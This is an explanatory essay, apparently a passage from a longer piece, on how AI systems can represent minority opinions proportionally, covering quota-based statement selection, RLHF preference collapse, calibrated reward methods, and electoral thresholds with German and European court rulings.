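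Groups below the quota fare less well. In the population of 1,000, suppose the loop has written four statements for the group of 520 and two for the group of 270. That leaves 250 people: 20 from each of those groups, plus the groups of 120, 60 and 30. The next statement has to please the 125th most satisfied person, so a statement for the group of 120 does best if five outsiders can accept it too. The group is therefore likely to get a softened version of its view. If those five outsiders come from the two largest groups, the last statement has to cover the other 35 people from those groups and everyone in the groups of 60 and 30, who may have almost nothing in common. The matching assigns everyone a statement, but it can't ensure that a small group's statement reflects its view.

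### A trial on abortion

Fish and colleagues implemented both queries with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a 0-to-6 scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was good at writing a statement for a given group but poor at finding people who might agree. The researchers therefore used clustering software to group people with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

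In August 2024, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and turned the answers into five statements, a quota of 20 people per statement. A fresh sample of 100 then rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to give the highest average rating. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the written answers and asked for five statements in a single prompt.

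| | Quota procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of a person's own statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People it captured "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People it captured "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People it captured less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all rated some statement from the rival output higher than any of them rated their own statements. Both numbers are far below 20, so neither output showed a violation of BJR. This is weak evidence that the outputs satisfy BJR, because the check covered only the five rival statements out of everything a model could write. The advantage over a single prompt is modest.

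Three of the five statements supported legal abortion as a private decision, in nearly the same words. One supported making abortion illegal in most cases, and one supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. This closely matches the original sample of 100 people. When the researchers grouped them by which of five example statements they rated highest, the two most strongly pro-choice examples accounted for 59.7 people (ties produce the fractions). Three of five statements would ideally represent 60.

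Another 8.3 of the 100 people preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. No statement in the quota output expressed that view, and eight people are too few to qualify for a statement on their own. The single prompt, which had no quota, did produce a statement in favour of a time limit. The quota output represents the 100 people more accurately, but a reader who wanted to know what positions exist would learn more from the time limit than from a third version of the case for choice.

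### Statements that cost words

In the abortion trial, each statement took one place, whatever its length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of places with a budget of B words. Each of n people controls B/n words, so a statement of c words needs c × n/B supporters. In the population of 1,000, a 200-word output gives each person a fifth of a word.

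| Group | Words it controls |
|---|---|
| 520 | 104 |
| 270 | 54 |
| 120 | 24 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 30 | 6 |

The number of supporters a view needs now depends on how briefly it can be stated. A 25-word statement still needs 125 supporters, but a 12-word statement needs only 60. The group of 30 is large enough for a statement of at most six words.

Boehmer and colleagues use a small example to show why an opinion's share of the space must match its share of support. Nine people hold an opinion and a tenth person holds the opposite. An output gives each opinion one statement of equal length, so everyone fully agrees with one of the two. This output satisfies a version of JR adapted to account for statement length, but they consider it highly misleading because the opinions get equal space despite their unequal support. The balanced version of the standard gives nine-tenths of the available words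 to the majority's opinion. Stating that the split was nine to one would also correct the impression, and it would leave more room for the dissenter's reason.

Word budgets also let us calculate how much a model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the support that the best possible statements would, and it makes no other errors, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be covered. For a 25-word statement in the example, the threshold rises from 125 people to 157, so groups just above the original quota are the first to lose the guarantee.

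Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on four collections of text. Three each contained 80 patient reviews of a birth control or obesity drug, with a budget of 160 words. The fourth contained comments by 41 people on improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a budget of 164 words. They compared PROSE with four alternatives, including single prompts and ordinary clustering. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated their own statements between 3.39 and 3.87 on average for PROSE and between 2.54 and 3.28 for the alternatives. Fourteen of the 16 differences were statistically significant. The 25th-percentile rating was also higher, at least 3.00 for PROSE and between 2.00 and 2.80 for the alternatives.

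One alternative allowed five statements of any length. Its outputs were two to three times as long as PROSE's, but they scored lower, partly because some people had no statement close to their view. This suggests that several short statements can serve small groups better than a few long ones.

GPT-4o gave all of these ratings and also wrote the statements; no reviewers or residents rated the statements themselves. Boehmer and colleagues used a separate, more elaborate prompt for the scoring to keep the two roles apart. The comparison still needs repeating with human raters, because general-purpose models agreed poorly with human judges in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

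### What inclusion costs other goals

Platforms tend to rank comments by popularity or civility, and a representation rule could force them to promote comments that score lower. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, measured how much the total score falls under such a rule. They used two discussions of campus protests and the right to assemble, each with about 300 participants, from Remesh, a platform where people write comments and vote on each other's. For each of ten questions, they selected the eight comments with the highest total score, first without constraints and then subject to JR. They did this with three scoring methods.

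| Score | People with no approved comment, without JR | With JR | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software rating of qualities such as compassion and reasoning | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The price is the score of the free selection divided by the score of the selection under JR, so a price of 1.05 means a loss of about 5%. The software's free selections already satisfied JR on all ten questions, so the requirement itself did not lower the scores. The loss came from the shortcut algorithm that Revel and colleagues used to find selections under JR.

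The second row matters most for dissenting groups. Platforms use scores like this one to find comments that appeal across political divides, but without JR, choosing comments by score left out 15% of people. Views on protest do not always follow party lines, so a score built on three political groups can miss a minority that cuts across them. JR doesn't need group labels because the votes determine the groups.

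Requiring JR lowered scores only slightly because opinion was not very fragmented. One or two comments were enough to satisfy JR on every question, which left at least six places for the comments with the best scores. Revel and colleagues proved that if people fall into g cohesive groups, and g is smaller than the number of comments selected, k, then the best total score without JR is at most k/(k − g) times the best with it. With eight comments and two groups, that limit is 8/6, or about 1.33. Without such groups, the ratio can reach 8 for the score based on political groups, and it has no upper limit for software that scores only the text. The experiment reordered old comments without showing the results to users, and it relied on Remesh's predictions for most of the votes because each participant had voted on only a few comments.

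If one or two comments satisfy JR, the rule places no constraint on the rest of the output. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) make this criticism in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* and test alternatives on six questions from the same discussions. They compare selection by popularity, by appeal across political groups and by variety of opinion with selection under JR, BJR and their own method. Their method follows BJR but avoids opinions similar to those already in the output, which addresses the kind of repetition seen in the abortion statements.

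No method did best on every measure. With two or three places to fill, the new method usually left the fewest people without an opinion they approved. With somewhat more places, selecting for variety alone could represent more people than JR or BJR. Selecting by popularity did about as well as selecting at random, or worse. Hafid and colleagues also measured how far the most neglected opinion was from anything in the output, because both JR and BJR allow a novel view with very few supporters to be left out.

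### Equal approval between sides

Stray and colleagues propose that a single answer to a political question should aim for equal approval from both sides rather than give them proportional space. Their standard, maximum equal approval, first rules out any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. It then selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

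They tested the standard in the PARETO study, their survey on 20 US issues. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged. Each of 200 questions had eight AI answers. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for one side, one arguing for the other and one giving each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

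| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. Equal approval is not enough by itself. Grok's default answer got almost identical approval from both sides, but both gave the two-paragraph answer higher approval.

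Stray and colleagues defend equality partly on grounds of fairness. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who did not know which side they would be on would have no reason to favour either. Stray and colleagues also argue that the purpose of neutrality is to let opponents trust the same source, and that an answer favouring one side will drive the other away.

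They respond to the objection that formal equality preserves existing imbalances of power. They reply that minorities often have less power, that equal approval gives a smaller side more weight than its numbers would, and that people disagree about which side has the power. They accept that some situations may justify giving one side's approval more weight, and that a developer could make the target proportional to each side's size. They also think that representing a position would be inappropriate in some cases, such as incitement to imminent violence.

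### Which sides count

The PARETO study fixed two sides for each issue in advance. In an appendix, Stray and colleagues acknowledge that real disputes often have more. They suggest choosing which to include by proportional clustering, a method that groups people by the similarity of their views and picks k positions to represent them. Among n people, it guarantees representation to every sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k. The method includes a position because enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is.

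Combining this entry rule with equal approval makes influence jump at the minimum group size. With 1,000 people and eight sides, a group of 125 has a claim to the same approval as the group of 520, while a group of 124 has no claim, though the method may still include it if there is room. Each side's score is an average over its members, so one person in the group of 125 affects the result 520/125 = 4.16 times as much as one person in the group of 520. If one member of the smaller group changes their mind, the other 124 are no longer guaranteed any influence.

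BJR has a cutoff at the same point, but it matters less because a group that just reaches the quota gains one of eight places rather than parity with the largest group. The change is even smaller with a word budget, where a group that shrinks from 125 members to 124 loses a fifth of a word.

Sampling error makes such a jump harder to justify. If exactly 12.5% of a large population holds a view, the group would be too small to count as a side in about half of all random samples. The jump also weakens the argument that equality protects the less powerful, since equality would protect only minorities large enough to count as a side.

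Making approval targets proportional to group size, as Stray and colleagues allow, would shrink the jump, but it would also mean aiming for an answer that small groups like less. It may be better to treat approval and space separately. The 120 might approve of a fair 24-word statement of their view as much as the 520 approve of their 104 words. If so, an answer could satisfy both groups equally without giving them equal space. The PARETO study doesn't show whether they would, because its balanced answers gave each side a paragraph.

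## Repeated answers and training: proportional shares without a cutoff

A quota needs a cutoff because one output has a limited number of places. A chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times doesn't need one, because it can spread the groups' views across many answers. Under distributional pluralism, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets 1% of the answers. In 10,000 answers for the population of 1,000, the group of 520 would get about 5,200 and the group of 30 would get about 300.

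The main attraction of proportional shares is that they change gradually. When one person switches views, a group's share of the answers changes by a tenth of a percentage point, whether the group has 30 members or 520. Under a quota of 125, a group that loses one member can lose its only guaranteed place. Always giving the most popular answer is even more abrupt. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tiny shift of opinion in a near-tie can then move a view from none of the answers to all of them.

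The simplest way to get exact proportions is to pick a person at random for each answer and give that person's favourite. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Every person's favourite can appear, and Kim and colleagues show that the rule also resists manipulation. If a group of 12% misreports how it ranks the other answers, its favourite will still come up only 12% of the time.

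### What a proportional stream gets wrong

Each user sees only a few of the answers. Someone who asks once has a 3% chance of getting the view of the 30, and would need to ask 99 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Of the people who ask once, 48% get one of the four dissenting views, possibly with no sign that most people disagree with it. All the views are represented across the full set of answers, but hardly any user learns what the disagreement is about. A developer could reduce this problem by having every answer mention all five views and varying only which one comes first.

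Proportional shares are also a bad guide to facts. If 10% of people wrongly believe that a vaccine causes an illness, one user in ten would get that belief as the answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, therefore ask for matching proportions only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or preference. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, think a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population on highly contested or sensitive issues, and they accept refusal when necessary. They see the most value in proportional sampling for creative work, such as writing stories or generating images.

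Random shares don't help with a default rule either. If 6% of a recipe assistant's users avoid meat and the assistant therefore asks a random 6% of users about their diet, 94% of the people who avoid meat won't be asked and will still get chicken recipes.

### How ordinary training removes minorities

Ordinary training often fails to produce proportional shares, even where they would suit the question. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that scores answers to predict those choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

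Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. The standard formula for fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the share who prefer A to

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. To get 70%, the gap between them must be ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Nothing is lost so far, because anyone who knows the gap can work out the 70/30 split.

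The loss comes in the next step. With no penalty, the model earns the highest average score by giving answer A every time. The same would happen if only 51% preferred A, as Xiao and colleagues note. With a penalty of weight β, the best the model can do is to give each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). For the two answers, this means

trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (7/3)^(1/β).

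If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the starting odds are 1. With β = 1, the trained odds are 7 to 3, which matches the 70/30 split in preferences. With β = 0.1, they are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives B even though 30% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

Smaller groups vanish faster. The table uses the same formula and an even starting model.

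| People who prefer B | B's share of answers, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 15.5% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 12% | 12% | 1.8% | 1 in 450 million |
| 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 1 in 1.2 quadrillion |

Nobody set a threshold here, but a group of 12% would in practice never appear at β = 0.1.

The starting model can also distort the shares. If it makes A nine times as likely as B, training with β = 1 still produces odds of 21 to 1 for A, and B's share falls from 30% to about 4.5%. If it makes B nine times as likely as A, B ends up with 79% of the answers although most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues treat this as the main source of bias. When they drew random pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model often gave one answer nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer texts tend to be less probable.

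The formula simplifies practice by assuming that training is completed perfectly and by treating A and B as single texts, when many texts can express one view. A low β can also correct a reward model that has misjudged the size of the gaps. But the direction of the effect is clear, and switching methods doesn't necessarily remove it. Kim and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average, also always gives the slightly larger side's answer in a near-tie.

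### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues proposed a remedy called preference matching. It replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximizes the average of

r(y) − ln π(y),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. The solution makes π(y) proportional to e^(r(y)), which gives 70/30 in the example whatever the starting model does. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, and it has no minimum size. It does assume that the scores accurately capture how many people prefer each answer.

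When this method was applied to text, one model produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The bonus for variety spreads probability over the enormous number of texts a language model can produce, most of which are meaningless.

The revised method brings back a cutoff. It matches preferences only among answers that have a probability of at least α under the starting model, and applies the ordinary penalty to the rest. The cutoff is based on how likely a text is, not how many people agree with it. But a small sect's phrasing may be rare in the starting model because the sect is small, and then the guarantee doesn't cover it.

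In tests on the two small models, the revised method reduced the mismatch between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of answers by 29% to 41%. However, the outputs were generally less varied than after standard training.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with several weighted ones. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. In the 70/30 example, reward models with 70% of the weight would score A higher.

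The developer trains a separate language model on each reward model. To answer in proportion, the system picks one of these language models at random according to the weights. It can also show answers from all of them, or use the one that best fits a user's stated preference.

The method needs no group labels. It also sets no minimum group size, because a reward model can have a weight of 3% or less. Few reward models are needed. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number required depends on how much error the developer accepts, not on how many people gave feedback. In their experiments on four datasets, two to four reward models often matched people's divided preferences better than any single model could, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

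The permitted error affects whether a small group can be left out. The error is an average of squared differences, so omitting the group of 30 (3%) and sharing its weight among the others adds at most 0.03² = 0.0009. A developer who accepts an error of 0.001 could therefore omit that group. Omitting the group of 120 (12%) could add as much as 0.12² = 0.0144, which would be easier to notice.

Small groups can also be removed on purpose. Halpern and colleagues worry that a calibrated set might include a reward model that rewards behaviour most people strongly reject. They prove that a developer can drop outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with people far more often than necessary, while limiting the added error.

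This option can work as a size threshold. Take a question with two answers, a perfectly calibrated set, and a share s of people who prefer the less popular answer. A reward model that sides with the majority disagrees with a random person with probability s, and one that sides with the minority does so with probability 1 − s. Suppose the developer drops any reward model that disagrees more than 11 times as often as the best one. The minority then loses its reward models if

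1 − s > 11s, or s < 1/12.

The theorem guarantees an average squared error of at most 0.01 even though groups below about 8.3% disappear. The test measures disagreement across all questions, so a group that dissents on only one subject is safer than one that dissents on everything. It does not measure harm, so it would drop a peaceful sect just as it would a violent movement of the same size.

If every reward model has to count equally, the quota from committee voting applies again. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to condense the rankings of n people into k rankings. One of its standards requires that if n/k people all put the same set of answers on top, at least one of the k rankings does too. With 1,000 people and eight rankings, the quota is again 125 people. This standard can always be met, but proportionality for every pair of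 answers is sometimes impossible. It is always possible when the answers lie on a single scale, such as left to right, and people prefer answers closer to their own position.

Pairwise comparisons also leave out information that exact proportions require. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison between two answers is a tie, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but B is the favourite of half the population. A method that uses only the comparisons cannot distinguish these populations, so it cannot reproduce random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues instead work out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons, then choose how often to give each answer so that every group is guaranteed at least some fraction of its share.

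### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach drops proportionality and prioritises whichever group the model serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts people into a fixed number of groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

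They first tested how using a single reward model affects a minority. GPT-4 simulated human raters from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. It also shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

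| Training | Correct predictions, majority | Correct predictions, minority | Wins, majority | Wins, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Worst-off group | n/a | n/a | 57.5% | 60% |

In the 1:1 row, "majority" and "minority" are two equal groups. At a ratio of only 2 to 1, the reward model did no better than chance for the minority, and training made the answers worse for that group. Training for the worst-off group did well for both groups, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data behind that model as split equally between them, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the gap is smaller.

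The method ignores group size, which favors small groups when preferences conflict. Suppose each of two groups gives its own answer a score of 1 and the other answer a score of 0. If the model gives answer A with probability p, the groups' average scores are p and 1 − p, and the lower of the two is highest at p = 1/2. A group making up 3% of people would therefore get its preferred answer half the time. With five groups that each prefer a different answer, each would get its answer a fifth of the time, so a member of the group of 30 would have about 17 times as much influence as a member of the group of 520.

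Training for the worst-off group works best when both groups can get what they want, as in another of the experiments. There, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. The single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while training for the worst-off group produced reviews that were positive and short.

A small group's protection then depends on which groups the developer recognizes, so the choice of how many groups to look for replaces the size threshold. If the method sorts the population of 1,000 into two groups, the 30 fall inside one of them and get no separate protection. If it sorts the population into five, the 30 are one of the groups and get the same protection as the others.

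Later work has changed how training weighs the groups. *MPO* (2025) shows that training for the worst-off group generalizes an older method of training on a weighted sum of several rewards. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version that keeps raising the weight of whichever demographic group has the largest errors. The survey reports that this version narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% on one fairness benchmark without lowering average performance. But demographic labels are of limited use for a dissenting group whose members differ in age, sex and ethnicity.

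*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the weights unchanged and evaluates each answer against the rewards of its own preference group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) confirmed in a controlled setting that averaging preferences serves minority groups worse, and recommends preserving differences between preferences when fitting the rewards. It also relied on fixed groups and does not establish how well the approach works in a deployed system.

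### What majority labels throw away

Matching and calibration both require counts of how many raters preferred each answer. Many datasets lack these counts because their makers reduced the raters' votes to a single majority label, which makes a 70/30 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the downsides of this approach. It used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged AI responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

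| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen from each set | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Whose ratings the researchers used had a smaller effect, with models trained on women's ratings scoring only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

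Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It measured how toxic the models' answers were, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, not how often they expressed a minority's view. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed. The weak result for full agreement may partly reflect a smaller training set, since raters agreed on few responses.

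In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Dominik Peters describes a problem with settling each prompt separately. In one example, 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, so majority voting on each prompt produces labels that always reject emojis. A proportional rule would track each rater across prompts and favour those who had lost most often, so that about 40% of the labels would recommend emojis. This requires data that identify which ratings came from the same person, and each person can rate only a few prompts.

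### Voting on each token

Peters also proposes using a proportional rule while a model writes. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token usually being a fragment of a word. The proposal is to have several models write together:

1. Each model represents one person or perspective, and may have a weight.
2. For the next token, each model approves every candidate to which it gives more than a certain probability.
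3. A voting rule chooses the token, giving more influence to models that have approved few of the earlier choices.
4. The models read the text so far and vote again.

The Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén devised the suggested rule in 1894. If the same 30% of voters agree on an option in every round, the rule is guaranteed to satisfy them in at least 30% of the rounds. If a committee used it to draft a compromise document, a single text would contain proportional shares, and each reader would see more than one draw.

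The guarantee means less for tokens than for whole decisions. A perspective with 3% of the weight is due about 12 tokens in a 400-token answer, and ordinary words such as "the" and "of" count towards that total. If all the models approve those words, the rule can meet its guarantee without including any of the minority's views.

Peters points out several practical obstacles. Models with more weight can overrule one with less weight mid-sentence, so it may never complete a sentence. Voting on whole sentences would avoid this, but two models would rarely propose the same one, so agreement would be hard to find. A model that keeps losing may also adapt to the text so far. For example, a model instructed to add emojis might stop proposing them after hundreds of tokens without any, because a sudden emoji would look out of place. Running n models also costs at least n times as much as running one.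 Peters presented the idea without a prototype.

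## Fixed percentages: what electoral thresholds are for

Many countries that elect parliaments by proportional representation set a legal threshold, a fixed percentage of the vote that a party must win to receive seats. With a threshold of 5%, a party with 4% of the vote gets no seats, while a party with 6% gets its full proportional share.

An AI developer could borrow this rule and leave out every view that fewer than 5% of people hold. The rule is easy to state and familiar from elections, but countries adopted thresholds to help parliaments govern, and AI answers don't serve that purpose.

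### Legal and implied thresholds

Even without a legal threshold, a party can be too small to win a seat, because each district has a limited number of seats. Under the D'Hondt formula, which Turkey and many other countries use, officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the seats to the highest results. In a district with M seats, a party with more than 1/(M + 1) of the vote is certain to win at least one.

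To see why, suppose a party has v votes and wins none of the M seats. Each seat then went to a rival whose votes, divided by the number of seats it would hold after winning that one, came to at least v. A rival that ends with s seats therefore has at least s × v votes, and the rivals together have at least M × v. Adding the party's own v votes brings the total to at least (M + 1) × v, so the party's share is at most 1/(M + 1).

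This is the same figure as the Droop quota, with seats in place of statements. In a district with three seats it is 25%.

An implied threshold can be higher than most legal ones. According to European Law Blog (2024), nine EU countries required 5% of the vote in elections to the European Parliament, four had lower thresholds and fourteen had none. Luxembourg, one of the fourteen, elects only six members, so a party there needs more than a seventh of the vote, about 14.3%, to be sure of a seat.

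The table compares the rules for national parliaments and applies each percentage to the population of 1,000.

| Country | Share of the national vote needed | Groups that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.67% | All five |
| Sweden | 4% | 520, 270, 120 and 60 |
| Germany | 5% | 520, 270, 120 and 60 |
| Turkey since 2022 | 7% | 520, 270 and 120 |
| Turkey before 2022 | 10% | 520, 270 and 120 |

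The Netherlands treats the whole country as one district with 150 seats, and a party needs 1/150 of the vote, the Hare quota, to win a seat. Sweden also lets a party with 12% of the vote in one constituency compete for that constituency's seats. In Germany, a party below 5% can still receive its share of seats if its candidates win at least three constituencies.

### A party that missed by 9,529 votes

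In Germany's election of February 2025, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a left-wing populist party founded the year before, won 4.981% of the vote and no seats. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), the liberal FDP also fell below the threshold, with 4.3%, and lost all 91 of its seats. Together, the parties that won no seats received 13.7% of the vote.

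The BSW fell 9,529 votes short of entering the Bundestag, Germany's national parliament, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. No party had ever missed by so little, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung der Bundestagswahl* (2026). The party calculates that those votes would have given it 35 seats.

They would also have changed who could govern. The coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD holds 328 of the 630 seats, although its parties won only 45% of the vote. If the BSW had taken 35 seats and the other parties had split the remaining 595 in the same proportions, the coalition would have had about 310, six short of a majority.

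The BSW asked for a recount, alleging that officials had credited some of its votes to Bündnis Deutschland, a party with a similar name just above it on the ballot paper. It estimated that officials might have miscounted about 33,000 of its votes. The Bundestag rejected the request in December 2025, by 426 votes to 129 according to The European Conservative's *Bundestag Rejects Votes Recount, BSW Turns to Constitutional Court*. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then dismissed the party's complaint as inadmissible in an order published in November 2026. The Court required concrete facts pointing to an error large enough to affect seats, and held that the BSW had offered only possibilities.

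A developer with a 5% cutoff would face similar disputes with worse data. It would have to estimate shares from a survey or from software that sorts comments by topic, whereas German officials count marked ballots. Such software can easily mistake one view for a similar-sounding one, which is the kind of error the BSW alleged. A random survey would need about five million respondents to reduce its margin of error to the gap between 4.981% and 5%.

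### The Turkish threshold in Strasbourg

In Turkey's election of November 2002, Mehmet Yumak and Resul Sadak stood for DEHAP, a left-wing party with strong Kurdish support, in the south-eastern province of Şırnak. Their party won about 46% of the province's vote but only 6.22% nationally, so it got no seats under the 10% national threshold. Two of the province's three seats went to a party with 14% of the local vote and the third to an independent candidate with less than 10%. Without the threshold, the same votes would have given DEHAP at least two seats.

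In Turkey's 2002 election, only two of eighteen parties passed the 10% threshold. The larger won 66% of the seats with 34% of the vote, and about 45% of votes went to candidates who were not elected. If people had voted the same way under Turkey's current 7% threshold, that share would have been about 20%, though the pro-Kurdish party DEHAP would still have missed the threshold. Under a 5% threshold, the share would have been about 9%.

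The two candidates argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the threshold violated the right to free elections. In its 2008 decision in *Yumak and Sadak v. Turkey*, the Court considered whether the threshold had a legitimate aim and was proportionate to it.

The Court accepted the aim of Turkey's 10% threshold, which was to make governments more stable by keeping parliament from splitting into too many parties, but it was more critical of the threshold's proportionality. The threshold was the highest in Europe, ahead of Liechtenstein's 8% and the 7% in Russia and Georgia, and the judges thought a threshold of about 5% was closer to common practice. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had recommended no more than 3% for well-established democracies. The Court concluded that a 10% threshold "appears excessive" in general.

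Yet the court upheld the threshold by 13 votes to 4, mainly because small parties had found ways around it. Independent candidates were exempt, so in 2007 DEHAP's successor ran its candidates as independents and won 20 seats with about 2% of the vote. Other small parties had put their candidates on larger parties' lists. The judges admitted that these tactics worked against the threshold's purpose by bringing small parties back into parliament.

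The four dissenting judges objected that the majority had accepted the stability argument without examining it. They cited evidence that Turkey had formed solid governments without such a high threshold, and argued that the threshold created more polarisation than stability.

In 1968 Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that gave seats only to candidates who reached the Hare quota, which is their district's votes divided by its seats. The rule kept small groups out using the same quota that justified representation (JR) uses to guarantee large groups a place.

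### The German rulings

Germany's Constitutional Court has been stricter than the European Court of Human Rights. In *Five per cent barrier clause in the law governing the European elections* (2011), it struck down Germany's 5% threshold for the European Parliament by five votes to three. The court reasoned that under proportional representation every vote should have the same influence on who sits in parliament, and that an exception needs a compelling reason. The judges reviewed the threshold closely because the parties that write election law can use it to exclude competitors.

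The legislature had to show that the European Parliament was reasonably likely to work less well without the threshold. Saying that small parties make decisions harder wasn't enough. Removing the threshold would have raised the number of parties in the parliament from 162 to 169, and its political groups had already absorbed many small parties. The German government depends on a stable majority in the Bundestag, but no government depends on one in the European Parliament.

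The two dissenting judges who wrote an opinion replied that the constitution also allows winner-takes-all voting, which can leave more than half of a constituency's votes without effect. They thought the legislature should be free to prevent problems before the parliament stops working.

Germany's legislature then tried a 3% threshold, and in *Three-percent electoral threshold in the law governing European elections unconstitutional* (2014) the Court struck that down too, again by five votes to three. It noted that about 1% of the vote was enough for a seat, so a 3% threshold still denied seats to parties that would otherwise have won them. (Germany has 96 seats, and 1/97 is about 1.03%.) The Court added that the legislature could change the law later if small parties caused problems. Justice Müller dissented, arguing that Europe would have to endure those problems until the next election.

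The question may come up again. EU countries agreed in 2018 to require thresholds of 2% to 5%. In *Challenges to Germany’s approval of the Direct Elections Act 2018* (2024), the Court held that challenges to Germany's approval of that change were inadmissible.

The Court still accepts a 5% threshold for the Bundestag in principle. In *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), it held that the threshold helps prevent a parliament of many tiny groups. But it found, by seven votes to one, that the law excluded more parties than this purpose required.

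The problem was the CSU, which runs only in Bavaria and has always formed a single parliamentary group with its sister party, the CDU. If the CSU fell just below 5% nationally, excluding it would not make parliament less fragmented, because its members would have joined the CDU's group anyway. The legislature could solve this by counting the two parties' votes together or changing the threshold in another way. Until it does, a party can also enter parliament by winning three constituencies.

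### What remains of the argument for AI

Electoral thresholds exist mainly to help parliaments form stable governments. That reason does not apply to an AI answer, because a reader who sees five views instead of four does not have to build a coalition from them. German judges rejected a 3% threshold for the European Parliament, which has less need of a stable majority than the Bundestag does, and an AI answer has no need of one.

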